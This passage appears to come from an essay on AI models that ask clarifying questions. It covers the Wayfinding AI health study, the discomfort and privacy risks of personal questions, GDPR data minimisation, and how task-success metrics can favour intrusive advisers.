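In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that asks clarifying questions. They built "Wayfinding AI" from Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompts and reinforcement learning, and improved it over four studies in which a total of 163 people asked their own health questions. When an early version asked questions for at least four turns before answering, 8 of the 10 participants in the first study preferred it to one that answered immediately. One participant said that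 working out how much information to give was sometimes one of their main problems.

In the second study, only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the assistant's questions. The others changed the subject, asked for more detail, or corrected the assistant. One stated her age and sex and told the assistant to be more specific. Some hadn't noticed the questions, which appeared in different places in long replies, and one thought they were rhetorical. A simulated user processes the whole reply, so training with one would probably not have revealed this problem.

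Sayres and colleagues therefore moved the answer to a separate column and left the questions in the main conversation. In the last study, 130 people used both this version, called the Wayfinding AI, and ordinary Gemini, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88 percent of its first replies, compared with 8 percent for ordinary Gemini. Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation, and its questions more relevant. But they did not clearly prefer either assistant for ease of use, efficiency, or future use.

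The conversations also became longer, especially those about the cause of symptoms, which averaged 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. Length did not differ significantly for other health topics, such as diets. Longer conversations could mean that people were more engaged or that they had to work harder to get an answer. With ordinary Gemini, people were more likely to change the topic or stop early, perhaps because they already had what they wanted. The study required at least three minutes with each assistant, so it is a poor test of whether people would abandon a conversation.

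Part of the benefit may come from the new two-column layout, which only the Wayfinding AI had. The study also measured people's impressions, not whether the advice was correct. It shows that many people welcome questions about their health when they understand the purpose of the questions and get a provisional answer at the same time.

### What answering a personal question costs

Even a quick answer can be unpleasant to give. Whether or not a fitness app recommends the right exercise, someone who tells it about an eating disorder may feel embarrassed, worry about who will read the answer, or be harmed later if the data leaks.

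We can learn little from these trials about how much people disclose when a chatbot asks, because most of the trials avoided private facts. Wu and colleagues asked participants to leave out identifying details and suggested inventing a character for personal statements. Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly to avoid personal information. Zhou and colleagues and Bean and colleagues gave participants roles to play. Sayres and colleagues' participants did discuss their own health, but they were volunteers using anonymous accounts, and the last study excluded mental health. People may disclose more under those conditions than they would to a commercial app.

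In a direct experiment, researchers could have different versions of the fitness adviser ask equal-sized groups of people about income, weight or illness, with and without giving a reason. They would record how many people answer, refuse or leave, and afterwards ask participants whether they lied or regretted answering. These rates could then go into the simulator, so that personal questions sometimes fail in training too.

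The law also limits what an assistant may collect. The data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing them. A question whose answer cannot change the recommendation would be hard to justify under this rule. But a question isn't necessary just because its answer could improve the recommendation. The fitness adviser might give slightly better advice if it knew a stranger's salary, but it could collect less data by asking how much they want to spend on exercise. Similarly, it can ask whether any injury rules out running without asking for a medical history.

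Task success doesn't measure how much personal information an agent asks for. Suppose one adviser asks for a budget and another asks about salary, rent and debts, and both recommend the right exercise 90 percent of the time. If success is the only reward, training doesn't favor the adviser that asks for less. A penalty for user effort may not help either, since most people can state their salary as easily as their budget.

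A success rate that leaves out people who quit can even make the more intrusive adviser look better. Suppose 100 people consult each adviser. The intrusive one drives away 20 and gives 72 of the remaining 80 the right exercise, a success rate of 90 percent. The other drives away 5 and gives 76 of the remaining 95 the right exercise, so it helps more people but has a success rate of 80 percent.

Counting everyone who started would correct that error but would not measure the discomfort of those who stayed. Zhou and colleagues found that people's ratings of an interaction were nearly the same whether τ-bench's automatic check had recorded a success or a failure. Of the interactions marked as failures, people considered 70.6 percent successful. Measuring how much personal questions bother people therefore requires asking those who answered them, as well as counting refusals and departures. A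 penalty based on those measurements could discourage a question about salary more than one about favourite sports, even if both take one turn.
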